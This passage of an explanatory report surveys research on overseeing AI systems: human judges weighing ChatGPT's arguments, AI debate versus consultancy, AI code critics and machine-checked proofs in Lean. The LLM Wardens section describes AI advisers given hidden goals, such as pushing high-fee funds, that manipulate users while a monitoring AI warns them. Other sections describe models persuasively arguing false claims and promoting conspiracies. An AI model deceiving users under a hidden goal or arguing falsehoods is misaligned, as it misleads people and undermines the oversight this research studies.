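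The arguments were hard to judge because ChatGPT could write a convincing case for a false claim. To support the claim about Torre, it simply stated that he ranked third. Participants most often chose the side that seemed stronger. In about a quarter of the explanations for their decisions, they said that both arguments had reached the same conclusion. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side when told to, which revealed the correct answer. A more capable model would give fewer clues of this kind.

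People took about two and a half minutes per claim when reading passages, compared with one minute when reading an explanation. Adding an explanation to the passages saved no time. No group reached the 78% that people would have scored by accepting ChatGPT's verdict on every claim. The best group, which had both passages and an explanation, scored about 77%.

### Debate before a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed supervising AI systems by having them debate each other, on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A judge who could not find a flaw herself might still recognise it when the opposing system points it out.

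Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, most of them from a university debating team, as stand-ins for future AI systems. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the judges' mistakes, the debater with the correct answer had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. When GPT-4 played the debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

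Judges did benefit from a more capable model. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with GPT-4-Turbo. Human judges scored 60% with no help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. They did no better when they could ask the debaters questions. The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. With AI judges, this raised accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy, where nobody could rebut a persuasive falsehood.

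GPT-4-Turbo scored about 92% on questions of this kind when it could read the story. An overseer who could trust the model to be honest would therefore have done better to ask it directly, but debate is meant for cases where the overseer can't trust it.

The result also depends on the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

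Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text or certified quotations. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One debate concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The truthful side argued that the policy restricted an existing market. The other side defended a false story in which such aircraft had never existed and the policy only funded early research. The experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom began with a false general belief about their topic.

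Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But only about 90 people judged debates in this condition, so 57.6% is not reliably better than tossing a coin. Combining several judges' verdicts after a debate, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Discussing the debate as a group did not make judges more accurate.

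How much debate helps judges also depends on their earlier beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and people with sceptical views both judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, but the mainstream group benefited more.

A debater can also win over judges by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Both sides had the same evidence and were told not to invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies or keep returning to an early point. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was accusing the right person.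 The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so differences between ordinary speeches might sway judges less.

People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Accuracy was also higher when the truthful side spoke first (63%, against 41%). But the study used only four mystery stories and never changed the speaking order within a story, so the second difference may have arisen because two of the stories were easier.

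When nobody argues back, true arguments may be no more persuasive than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI shifted average belief substantially in either direction. Corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments, which gives some support to the idea that an opposing voice helps, even if it comes later.

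### Criticism written by AI

An AI critic can look for faults in an answer without having to defend one of its own. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug, so the researchers could train the critic on known bugs. The trained critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. For code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

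The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, because they were programmers who could look at the line in question and see whether the bug was real. A non-expert may find an invented fault as convincing as a real one.

She could still use the criticism, without understanding it, to decide which answers to send to an expert. Suppose a quarter of answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. An answer it objects to then has a 57% chance of being wrong, and an answer it passes has an 8% chance. This works only if someone has measured how often the critic is right on similar answers, and if the critic doesn't share the first model's misconceptions.

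*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested such an alarm on conversations. In the experiment, 120 people made decisions with an AI adviser, such as which fund to invest in or which candidate to hire. In half of the conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. A second, weaker AI read the conversation and could privately warn the user. Advisers with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4% of the time without the second AI and 30.4% of the time with it.

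Warnings also made people less likely to take good advice from honest advisers, by 8.6 percentage points. Half of the advisers in the experiment were dishonest, which is presumably far more than most people meet. If *p* is the share of conversations with a dishonest adviser, and both kinds of mistake count equally, the warnings do more good than harm only when

$$35p > 8.6(1-p),$$

which means that about one adviser in five would have to be dishonest. The two mistakes may not be equally bad, though. Some people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder simply offered it the particular files it needed, which cost them little.

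### Why the results differ

The experiments set people different tasks, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. But the differences between them follow a pattern.

| Experiment | Evidence people could consult | Did people see which answer the AI preferred? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation | None | Could ask (right 75% of the time) | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, research | The web | Yes (right 75% of the time) | 73–74% |
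| Si and colleagues, passages only | Wikipedia | No | 73% |
| Michael and colleagues, debate | Certified quotations | No | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Certified quotations | No | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | None | No | 58% |

Judges did best when they had evidence that neither side could fake. In the story experiments, a debater could settle a question by quoting a decisive sentence, and the judge knew the quote was genuine. Carro and colleagues' judges had only the debaters' claims about what had happened in the 1970s. The web falls between these two cases because it contains the evidence along with pages that are wrong or irrelevant.

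Seeing the AI's preferred answer also affects people's judgment. Freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study began their research with a recommendation that was probably right, and they became more confident in it whether or not it was. A debate judge sees two answers on equal terms, but researchers achieve this by having half of the arguments defend a false answer, and the 50% baseline from guessing is easy to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method did better than people who simply heard a modern model argue for its preferred answer.

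The third difference is who holds the missing knowledge, and whether they can pass it on. In the story experiments, the debaters held it, and it was often a plot fact any adult could understand. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the participants seem to have held some of what the model lacked. A dispute over the treatment of a rare heart condition may depend on knowledge that takes years to acquire, so a genuine quotation from a cardiology journal might not help a non-expert choose between two debaters who interpret it differently. This is also why highly skilled non-specialists did poorly on the GPQA science questions even with web access.

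### Machine checking

In some fields, a computer can check the reasoning, so nobody has to judge which argument sounds better. *Formal verification* means writing a statement and its proof in a language precise enough for a program to check every step. In Lean, one such language, a small core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules.

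Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). He released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). At ten seconds a line, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 23 years to read the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes computer checks that also confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines, which would take about five weeks to read at the same speed.

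People still have to check what the computer has proved. The Riemann hypothesis states that wherever the zeta function equals zero, the input is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part ½. A mathematician must confirm that the Lean statement matches this, that it defines the zeta function correctly and that the proof adds no assumptions. She can do this without following the proof. It helps if experts wrote the statement before anyone had a proof, because then the AI could not have chosen a version that was easier to prove.

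A small mistake in the statement can make a valid proof worthless. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets an account go below zero. In Lean, natural numbers can't be negative, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. If the formal description represents balances as natural numbers, the proof is trivial, and it doesn't show that the bank would refuse to pay out £5 from an account containing £3. The kernel would accept the proof, and an overseer who didn't know this rule about subtraction would probably accept the description.

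The method suits mathematics and theoretical computer science best, since their claims can be stated exactly and follow from agreed axioms. It also works for software and computer chips when someone can specify precisely what they should do. Engineers have used it to verify an operating system kernel, seL4, and a compiler, CompCert. But the guarantee covers only what the specification covers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, caused by mistaken assumptions about the surrounding software and other parts that the proofs relied on.

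Medicine, history and most of law don't allow this kind of proof. Whether a drug is safe for a patient depends on trials and on facts about that patient, and lawyers disagree about what words such as "reasonable" require. A program can still recalculate a dose from a patient's weight, apply a tax rate to an income or confirm that a quotation appears in the cited judgment, much as the software did for the debaters' quotations. But the overseer, or an expert she consults, has to decide whether the weight is right, whether that tax rate applies and whether the judgment supports the conclusion.
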